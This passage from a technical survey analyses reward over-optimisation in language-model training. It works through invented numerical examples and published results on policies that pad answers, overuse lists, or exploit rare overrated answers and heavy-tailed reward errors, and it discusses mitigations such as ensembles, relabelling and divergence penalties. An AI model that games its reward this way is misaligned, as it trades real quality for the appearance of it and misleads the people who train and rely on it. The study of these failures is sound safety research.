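| Reference | 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| First run | 80% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Second run | 20% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Third run | 100% | none | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The second run improved its answers without making them longer. The third run's long answers are worse than the reference policy's, which is what padding would produce, but this doesn't show in the overall average. The first run is ambiguous because its longer answers might contain more facts, or the gold model might score longer answers higher whatever they contain. Comparing answers of equal length therefore understates the improvement when some of the extra length adds information.

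The calculation needs answers of similar length from before and after optimisation, and there may be few of them. On two of their three datasets, Singhal and colleagues found little overlap in length between the starting model's answers and the optimised policy's, so they repeated the analysis on a policy trained with three times the KL penalty. A developer could also sample many more answers from the reference policy and keep the long ones.

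To resolve the first run's ambiguity, the developer could take answers from several points along the curve, pad them by rewriting twice as Reber and colleagues did, and score the results with both reward models. If padding raises the learned reward but doesn't change the gold reward, the increase measures how much the policy gains from padding at that point. If padding changes the gold reward, the gold model is unfit for the test. Testing several points matters because a reward model may respond differently to the policy's later answers than it did to those in the audit.

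Another option is to add known biases to the language model that judges the answers, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They can then observe when the training reward and the real one diverge, and they know which bias is responsible. An artificial bias may be easier or harder for a policy to find than a natural one, so this approach is better for testing detection methods than for testing a particular reward model.

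Plotting the proxies takes less work. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, tracked length, citations and legal jargon while the learned reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 and the true reward stayed near zero. Length grew by 1.89 standard deviations, and citations and jargon by about 0.6 each. Many answers reached the maximum length allowed in training. This method identifies which features grew, but not how much each one contributed to the reward.

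Varying the amount of preference data would help distinguish reward models like A and B. A gap that shrinks with more comparisons comes from estimation error, while one that persists comes from the labels or from what the network can represent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes the number of comparisons in its scaling law. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated relabelling provides a related check, since it predicts that fresh labels reduce only the loss from β.

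Comparisons between a repaired reward model and the original should plot more than gold reward against training step, because a reward model that merely slows learning also delays the peak in gold reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) guards against mistaking slower learning for a repair by also tracking the full training reward, the gap between the training and gold judges, and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts.

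These measurements depend on a gold standard that stays accurate on the optimised policy's answers, and few studies check this. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts on answers written by GPT-4 models, not on the long, claim-heavy answers their own training produced. A few hundred expert judgements at the start of training, at the apparent peak and at the end would show whether expert ratings peak where the gold model's scores do, provided the experts have time to check the claims.

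## Predicting what hard optimisation does to a mixed reward

An over-optimisation curve describes one policy, up to the point where its training stopped. Several papers analyse mathematically what happens when a policy optimises a mixture of quality and something else as hard as it can. Depending on the assumptions, quality rises forever, levels off, returns to its starting level or falls below it, so the forecast for a language model depends on which assumptions it meets.

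### When a correlate of quality is good enough

The following example is invented, and its arithmetic doesn't come from any paper. Each answer the reference policy writes has some informativeness I and some padding e. Across answers, these are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length is

L = 0.8 I + 0.6 e,

which also has a standard deviation of 1. Quality is I, and the reward is L, so the reward model scores nothing but length.

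The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(L/β). Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(ax) moves its mean to a without changing its shape, which gives a KL divergence of a²/2 nats. Average informativeness therefore rises by 0.8/β, average padding by 0.6/β and average length by 1/β. At β = 0.5, length rises by 2 and informativeness by 1.6, so optimising for length alone improves the answers a good deal. The KL divergence is 2 nats, with 1.28 from informativeness and 0.72 from padding. Best-of-19, which has about the same KL divergence, raises informativeness by about 1.5.

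A policy could also make its answers longer by the same amount in other ways.

| How length rises by 2 | Change in informativeness | Change in padding | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reweighting | +1.6 | +1.2 | 2.00 |
| More information only | +2.5 | 0 | 3.13 |
| More padding only | 0 | +3.33 | 5.56 |
| Padding that displaces information | −0.5 | +4.0 | 8.13 |

Exact reweighting reaches a given reward with the least KL divergence, and it preserves the relation between length and quality in the data because answers of the same length get the same multiplier. At any given length, the mix of informative and padded answers stays the same as under the reference policy. A policy that learns to pad changes that mix. It uses 5.56 nats without becoming more informative, whereas exact reweighting with the same budget would raise informativeness by 2.7.

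A KL penalty therefore discourages pure padding in this example, but only if training gets close to the optimum, which reinforcement learning may not do. Adding filler to every answer is probably easier to learn than giving more knowledgeable answers, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward.

### The share of a gain that is real

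The same setting gives the formula for regressional loss. Let the learned reward be q + u, where q is the true reward and u is an independent error, both normal with mean zero. Choose k so that q − k(q + u) has zero covariance with the learned reward:

Var(q) − k (Var(q) + Var(u)) = 0, so k = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

The learned reward q + u and the difference q − k(q + u) are jointly normal with zero covariance, so they are independent, and the difference averages zero at every value of the learned reward. Answers with a learned reward of c therefore have an average true reward of k × c. Reweighting answers by their score alone preserves this relation, so average true reward rises by a fraction k of any gain in average learned reward.

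In the length example, q is 0.8 I and u is 0.6 e, with variances of 0.64 and 0.36. When the reward rises by 2, q rises by 0.64 × 2 = 1.28, and I rises by 1.28/0.8 = 1.6, as before. The derivation doesn't depend on whether u is random error or a bonus for padding, which is why the two reward models in the previous section gave identical curves.

Gao and colleagues give this formula and show that it also holds approximately for an error with any distribution, if the true reward is normally distributed and the error stays within a small range.

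Under the KL-penalised objective, independent error does even less harm than the formula implies. The multiplier exp((q + u)/β) is the product of exp(q/β) and exp(u/β). If u has the same distribution at every level of quality, the second factor has the same average at every level and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The optimal policy then has the same distribution of quality as it would if the reward were q alone, with the same β. The error only adds to the KL divergence. In the example, padding accounts for 0.72 of the 2 nats, and informativeness would have risen by 2 instead of 1.6 if all 2 nats had gone to it.

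Error that depends on quality doesn't cancel, because the spurious feature's multiplier, in the terms of *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, then differs between levels of quality. If bad answers tend to have more of the feature, the feature works against quality, and more strongly as β shrinks.

A simple rule predicts whether the next step of optimisation will help. If 1/β rises by a small amount δ, each answer's probability changes by a factor of about 1 + δ × (its reward − the average reward). Average quality therefore changes by

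δ × covariance of quality and reward,

where the covariance is over the answers of the current policy. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy is a special case, since p(1 − p) × (reward gap) is the covariance between agreement and reward.

A developer usually knows this covariance only for answers from the reference policy or the preference data. In the normal example that is enough, because reweighting shifts the distribution without changing its shape, so the covariance stays at 0.8. In the examples below, the covariance starts positive but does not stay positive under reweighting.

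### A ceiling on informativeness

Many questions have a limited number of relevant facts. Suppose that informativeness in the length example cannot exceed 2, and that each unit of padding lowers quality by 0.3. Without the ceiling, each increase of 1 in 1/β would add 0.8 for informativeness and subtract 0.18 for padding, a net gain of 0.62. The table, also calculated for this report, shows the effect of the ceiling.

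| 1/β | Learned reward | Informativeness | Padding | Quality | Quality without the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| 3.5 | 2.41 | 1.43 | 2.1 | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 3.52 | 1.70 | 3.6 | 0.62 | 3.72 |

Quality peaks at 1/β = 3.5 and then falls, while the learned reward keeps climbing. By then most of the policy's answers are close to the maximum informativeness, so the reward can distinguish them only by their padding.

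Only about 2% of the reference policy's answers would have exceeded the ceiling in the original example, so an audit of ordinary answers would find a strong correlation between length and quality and little sign of a limit. The same reasoning may explain why the gold reward rose and then fell under Kim and Seo's length-only reward. Closed questions have low ceilings, which is presumably why Kim and Seo's best reward did not use length there.

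### A rare bad answer with the top score

The appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The reward is 0.6 times the answer's true probability of being acceptable, plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

| Answer | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
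| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reference policy's average acceptability is 0.743. Reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88 across its answers, because the bad answer is rare. But the bad answer has the highest reward, so the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on it as β approaches zero, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

The paper gives only this limit. The approach to the limit is easy to calculate for best-of-n, because it selects the bad answer whenever that answer appears among the n draws.

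| n | Share of bad answers | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |

Four draws give the best result, and 19 or more give a worse result than no optimisation. Developers commonly use more draws than that. With the KL penalty, acceptability peaks at about 0.86 after 0.6 nats and returns to its starting value after 1.1 nats.

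The example needs an answer that the reference policy can write, that scores above every good answer, and that is worse than the average answer. Language models very probably meet these conditions for some prompts, since audits keep finding features that reward models like and judges dislike. What matters is how rare the bad answer is. Under the KL penalty, a bad answer overtakes a good one when

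(lead in reward) / β > log(how many times rarer the bad answer is).

In the example, the bad answer scores 0.02 higher than the good one but is 24.5 times rarer, so it becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 0.006. The same rule explains why, in the earlier comparison, an optimal policy would adopt invented quotations but not triple spaces.

The rule applies to policies that only reweight the reference policy's answers. A policy that has drifted during reinforcement learning may write the bad answer far more often than the reference policy, and a developer who estimated the risk from the reference policy's answers would then underestimate it.

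### Errors with heavy tails

The three-answer example has a highest possible reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards whose error can be enormous. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), grows without limit as x increases. Very large values are therefore more common than under any exponential distribution. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

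Their Theorem 1 concerns a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It says that another distribution exists whose mean is as high as anyone likes and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as anyone likes. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a very high threshold t and a target gain c.
2. Scale up the probability of all outcomes above t until together they occur a fraction c/t of the time, and scale down everything else slightly.
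3. The mean rises by at least about c, because outcomes above t now occur c/t of the time and each is worth more than t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

The figures below are for a gain of at least 10 points. The heavy-tailed variable exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the light-tailed one with probability exp(−t).

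| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, a policy can behave like the reference policy 9,999 times in 10,000, write one vastly overrated answer the rest of the time, and raise its mean reward by 10 points with almost no KL divergence. With the light tail, relying on rarer and larger outcomes does not reduce the KL divergence needed for the same gain. Theorem 2 shows more generally that, for a light-tailed distribution, a limit on KL divergence limits the mean.

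Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A policy builds an answer one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so every reweighting of whole answers corresponds to some policy. If true quality is light-tailed and the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high reward but KL divergence close to zero, and hence almost no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the optimal policy also fails here, because the average of exp(reward/β) is infinite for every β.

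The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty, in which case quality could grow too. They worry more about holding the KL divergence at a fixed target. They argue informally that a policy can then raise its reward by making rare overrated answers more extreme, and stay at the target by giving up quality in its other answers.

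Their Theorem 5 covers selection that keeps only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is close to best-of-n and involves no KL penalty. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept answers returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very large sum of two independent quantities usually comes from one extreme value, which here is nearly always the error. Quality may rise at moderate thresholds before the gain disappears.

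### Errors with light tails

Kwa and colleagues also give a hopeful counterpart, Theorem 4. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The printed proof looks circular because one of its steps assumes that quality grows without limit. A direct argument is that independent error cancels out, leaving a policy optimised for quality alone.

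That argument holds only if the tails are thinner than any exponential. Suppose the probability of an error above x is exp(−x) and the probability of quality above x is exp(−2x). As β falls to 1, average quality rises only from 0.5 to 1, and at β = 1 or below no optimal policy exists. Theorem 6, the counterpart for thresholds, does assume that the error has the thinner tail.

The normal example satisfies these conditions, but real answers probably don't. Quality has a ceiling for many questions, and Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. They also show that independence can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of quality, even when the error is light-tailed. In their example, quality is standard normal. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other answers get no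 error. Answers that score above 2 have an average quality of about 0.57, and answers that score above 4 have an average of only about 0.32. Without error, these averages would be 2.4 and 4.2.

Kwa and colleagues state that average quality approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because among the answers with errors, the better ones need a smaller error to reach the threshold. Their point still holds, since average quality stays below a fixed limit however hard the optimiser selects. The reward model gives its highest scores to the kind of answer it scores least reliably.

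This condition could plausibly arise with a language model if, for example, the reward model scored short factual replies accurately and long speculative ones erratically. Optimisation would then favour long speculative replies, even if their scores weren't too high on average.

### The measured tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards are heavy-tailed using two reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short answers written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama answers. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

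Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also ran a search that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's answers. Llama would almost never write this sequence, which has a natural log probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama.

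The evidence suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a threat for these two reward models at the levels of optimisation the samples cover. Several things limit it:

- The measurements are of the reward, not of its error, which nobody can observe without the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed reward with heavy-tailed error possible but unusual.
- A sample of 16,000 answers says little about events rarer than one in 16,000, and Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws.
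- The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.
- The sequences had at most 1,024 tokens, and the Llama answers at most 133. Longer answers give a reward model more room for error.

A network that reads a limited number of tokens has finitely many possible inputs, so its reward has a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range. The result could still matter for a reward with a very wide range, such as profit from trading.

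Light-tailed error that was independent of quality would let quality keep rising, so light tails alone don't explain the curves of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think error probably depends on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Other possibilities they mention include heavy tails that a better search would find, or heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models than in the open ones they tested. Dependence seems the better explanation, because the ceiling and the three-answer example both produce a rise and a fall without heavy tails, and the long, padded answers from optimised policies fit it well.

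### What happens to attributes the reward omits

A reward can also fail by leaving out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes, all of which people value, and a resource constraint that limits how much of everything is possible at once. The optimiser's reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others.

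Under their Theorem 1, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the optimiser could score higher by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose total value is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6 (invented values), for a total of 16. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. It may pass close to the best state on the way. In their own simulation,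 value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, and it eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes were rewarded.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse. If this holds, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the reward eventually pushes value below any chosen level. The condition is also necessary. A simpler sufficient condition relies mainly on diminishing returns, meaning that as an attribute grows, its value relative to its cost must shrink towards zero.

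Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two attributes, x and y, with neither below zero. Value is x + y, the reward is x, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The optimiser ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. If it starts at x = y = 3, value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts at x = y = 2, value rises from 4 to 4.25. The condition of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee that optimisation lowers value. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although the same failure can occur with such a measure.

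Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when at least one omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation ends in a state worse than the starting one. The condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a numerical scale of value.

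For language models, Actual Balance is plausible when the omitted attribute is accuracy. A chatbot whose answers are somewhat accurate is better than one whose answers are as inaccurate as possible, however complete those are. The other assumptions hold less reliably:

- **The reward ignores the attribute.** This is nearly true of a rubric that doesn't list it. A learned reward model responds to almost everything in a text, usually with the wrong weights, which Neth treats as a different kind of proxy. It comes closest to omission when it can't detect the attribute at all, such as whether an obscure claim is true.
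- **Attributes compete for a limited resource.** Completeness competes with conciseness, and with accuracy if each extra claim may be wrong. Politeness and accuracy need not compete, and an omitted attribute can survive if cutting it gains nothing.
- **The optimiser can reach any feasible state.** A policy near its reference can't, and nor can one whose training stops early.

The results of the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues match the predicted direction. Completeness, which the rubrics rewarded heavily, rose while conciseness and factual correctness fell. Safety, which competes less with completeness, barely changed.

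None of the omitted qualities reached its minimum, and the theorems don't predict when one would. Neth notes that his results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, describe only the long run, and that predicting the speed of the decline would take further assumptions about the path the optimiser follows. A developer can't use any of these results to find a safe stopping point without knowing how quality and reward vary together among answers the policy hasn't yet written.

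## Limiting or refreshing optimisation when the separation is incomplete

A reward model that still gives credit for padding can be useful if the developer doesn't optimise too hard against it. In the earlier three-answer example, best-of-4 improved the answers even though the bad answer had the highest score. Developers who can't fully separate quality from its proxies can stop early, collect new labels as the policy changes, combine several reward models, or penalise the policy for moving too far from the reference model. Each of these limits some errors in the reward but not others.

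### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made reward models harder to over-optimise, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that, in a simplified model,

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. The model treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from one normal distribution, and the reference policy picks answers without regard to reward. The proof bounds the gain in two ways.

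1. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen answer is normally distributed. Raising its mean by a standard deviations costs at least a²/2 nats, so K nats can buy at most √(2K) standard deviations.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than choose the best of those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

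Extra labels raise the bound slowly because it depends on their number through a logarithm. If p is close to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log(1 + 2pM) from 7.6 to 13.3, which raises the bound by about a third. If only 1% of answers suit a given prompt, the same increase in comparisons raises the bound by 69%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow like log(pM), but this doesn't specify where to stop. Their best construction compares every pair among √(2M) answers and guarantees a gain based on log(p√(2M)), which is about half the logarithm in the upper bound. Nobody has measured p, but with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the two formulas would put the stopping point at 6.7 and 13.3 nats. In best-of-n, these correspond to about 2,100 draws and more than a million.

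The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers to chatbot prompts, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. It measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and compared formulas for how this peak depends on M.

| Formula fitted to the peak | Variance explained, 0.6-billion model | Same model, noisy labels |
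|---|---|---|
| a + b√(log M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| a + b log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| a + b√M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| a + bM | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The peak clearly grows about as slowly as a logarithm. The evidence for the square root is weaker. Tests on the larger models favoured it, but the plain logarithm fits the smallest model equally well. The fits also include a free constant a, so they don't test the predicted one-third increase. Reweighting the sampled answers by exp(reward/β) gave similar results, but nobody trained a policy. The experiment locates each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have.

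The theory doesn't model features of answers, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model generalises through properties such as length. The learned reward in the construction is the average true reward given the labels, so a policy's average learned reward always equals its average true reward. Harder optimisation can therefore make the gain level off but can't reverse it. The theorem bounds the gain a developer can expect from finite data, but it can't show whether that gain consists of informativeness or padding. If raters reward padding, σ measures the spread of a reward that includes padding.

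### Renewing the labels

Optimisation produces answers unlike those in the original comparisons, so the developer can have raters compare the new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. One round that covers a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) gives a gold reward of d(α − β log d). If the developer splits the distance into k rounds with a fresh reward model for each, every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

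d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single round at d = 10 gives 3.09, almost the peak of the curve. Four rounds at d = 2.5 add 1.81 each, for a total of 7.25.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they say the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. It fails at k = 20, where it predicts a gold reward of 12.1, which is higher than the 10 it would give with no over-optimisation (β = 0).

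They also point out that new rounds do not change the α term, so the regressional loss remains. On their interpretation, fresh labels correct extrapolation errors but not the error present from the start.

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can correct extrapolation errors. For example, if the policy has started writing much longer answers than the original comparisons covered, raters who find them tedious will vote against them, and the retrained reward model will stop rewarding the extra length.

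When features always occurred together, as in the example where every fact took 50 words, a policy that starts to pad produces the evidence needed to separate them, but only if the new pairs differ in padding. If the policy pads every answer equally, comparing its answers with each other provides no such evidence, so some pairs should include answers from the reference policy. New labels don't always help, as Tien and colleagues found with their robots.

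**Proxies that raters like.** If raters approve of flattery, every new round of labels confirms it, and the formula can't register the failure.

### Combining several reward models

In 2023, two groups tested whether an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task, could catch errors that a single model misses. The invented scores below illustrate the idea and its limit. The last column is the mean minus half the variance, which lowers the score when the members disagree.

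| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Good answer, padded | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the bad answer above the good one. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance corrects this, but all three rules favour the padded answer because every member of the ensemble rewards padding.

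Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward, and in one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, they saw no over-optimisation when they scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a penalty for variance. Using the mean alone still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

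Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its gold reward considerably. These results are strong for errors caused by randomly flipped labels. The flips were unrelated to length or tone, so the experiment didn't test proxies that raters consistently favour.

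Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and made the ensemble members more diverse. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then built five reward models from each copy. All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same test accuracy, but two from different copies chose different answers in best-of-16 more than half the time.

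On a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared summaries selected by best-of-n with the reference policy's summaries. It scored the selected summaries higher 85.3% of the time on average when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble of five models built from the same copy of T5 did, and 90% when the five were built from different copies. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles built from different copies over-optimised least often. A separate judge that had not been trained on the preference data detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did, which suggests that the larger model shared some of the ensembles' errors.

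Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the optimised policies had acquired and found several that the ensemble did nothing to stop.

- For a chat assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The amount of text copied from the source also doubled.
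- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple rater preference for lists doesn't explain why they spread. Some of those lists may have been good answers, but the policy would have adopted them whether or not they were. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well close to the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

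Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal a proxy they all share. If each member's score is q + s + e, where q is quality, s is a shared bonus for padding and e is an error peculiar to that member, then the differences between members contain only e. Averaging the members shrinks e but leaves s intact. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the formula for regressional loss implies that one-third of any gain in score is a gain in quality for a single model, 45% for an average of five, and less than half however many are averaged.

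More variety would help only if some members did not reward the proxy. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later designs that reduce computation by giving one shared network several output layers, or by averaging the weights of separately trained reward models. Members that share more of their network probably share more of its biases. A member trained on edited pairs might disagree with the others about padding, but a developer who had such a model would already have done much of the work of separating quality from padding.

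### Penalties with a guarantee

A penalty on distance from the reference policy does not require a second estimate of the reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) asked how strong such a penalty must be to rule out harm. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the behaviour of the reference policy. They say reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

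In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars on a simulated road are meant to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for this under ordinary driving, but the optimised cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

Their guarantee uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For a chatbot, this is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the ratio of new to old probability, minus one. Measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward across the reference policy's answers. Then

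true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

1. Rescale both rewards so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of one under the reference policy. The quantity (learned reward − r × true reward) then has variance 1 − r².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, reweighting the reference policy's answers changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ².
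3. So learned gain − r × true gain is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

In the earlier example, where the reward is length and quality is informativeness, r = 0.8. The optimal policy under the KL penalty gives these figures.

| Learned gain | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Guaranteed gain in quality | Actual gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
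| 1 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 8.5 | −0.31 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 54 | −2.99 | 1.6 |

The guarantee ends at about 0.9 nats, roughly best-of-5, while quality is still rising steadily. It ends this early because it has to hold for every true reward with the same correlation to the proxy, including ones under which very long answers are terrible. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can rule out reward hacking without guaranteeing any improvement.

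In other cases the caution is worthwhile. The objective maximises the learned reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the learned reward times √(1 − r²). In the three-answer example, where r is 0.88, the resulting policy writes the good answer 95% of the time and the bad one 5%. Average acceptability is 0.87, above both the guaranteed minimum of 0.83 and the 0.4 that unlimited optimisation produces.

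Under a KL penalty, heavy-tailed error lets a policy gain a lot of reward with little divergence. A χ² penalty also prevents this. In the earlier calculation, a policy gained 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats by writing a one-in-a-billion answer 1% of the time. Its χ² divergence is about 100,000. By step 2, raising any reward with finite variance by ten standard deviations requires a χ² divergence of at least 100.

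Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties on a language model, with a large reward model as the gold standard and a smaller one as the learned reward. The gold reward fell from 16.37 for the reference policy to 9.16 after optimisation without a penalty, but reached 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty (0.27), so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. They report results at the best strength for each penalty, judged by the gold reward. They didn't train a policy directly on the gold reward because they found that enough optimisation could hack that too.

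The choice of penalty matters more for a system that acts over many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but produced very different glucose levels. Penalising differences in actions failed to improve on the reference policy. Instead penalising differences in the situations and actions that the policy reaches, which Laidlaw and colleagues call its occupancy measure, improved the true reward from −72.6 to −47.6. Training on the true reward gave −43.4. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that answers once, but not for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

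*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition and looks for the policy with the best worst-case true reward. The worst case for a policy is the lowest value it gets under any true reward function that has a correlation of r with the learned one. The developer sets r, and a duality argument reduces this max-min problem to a simpler one.

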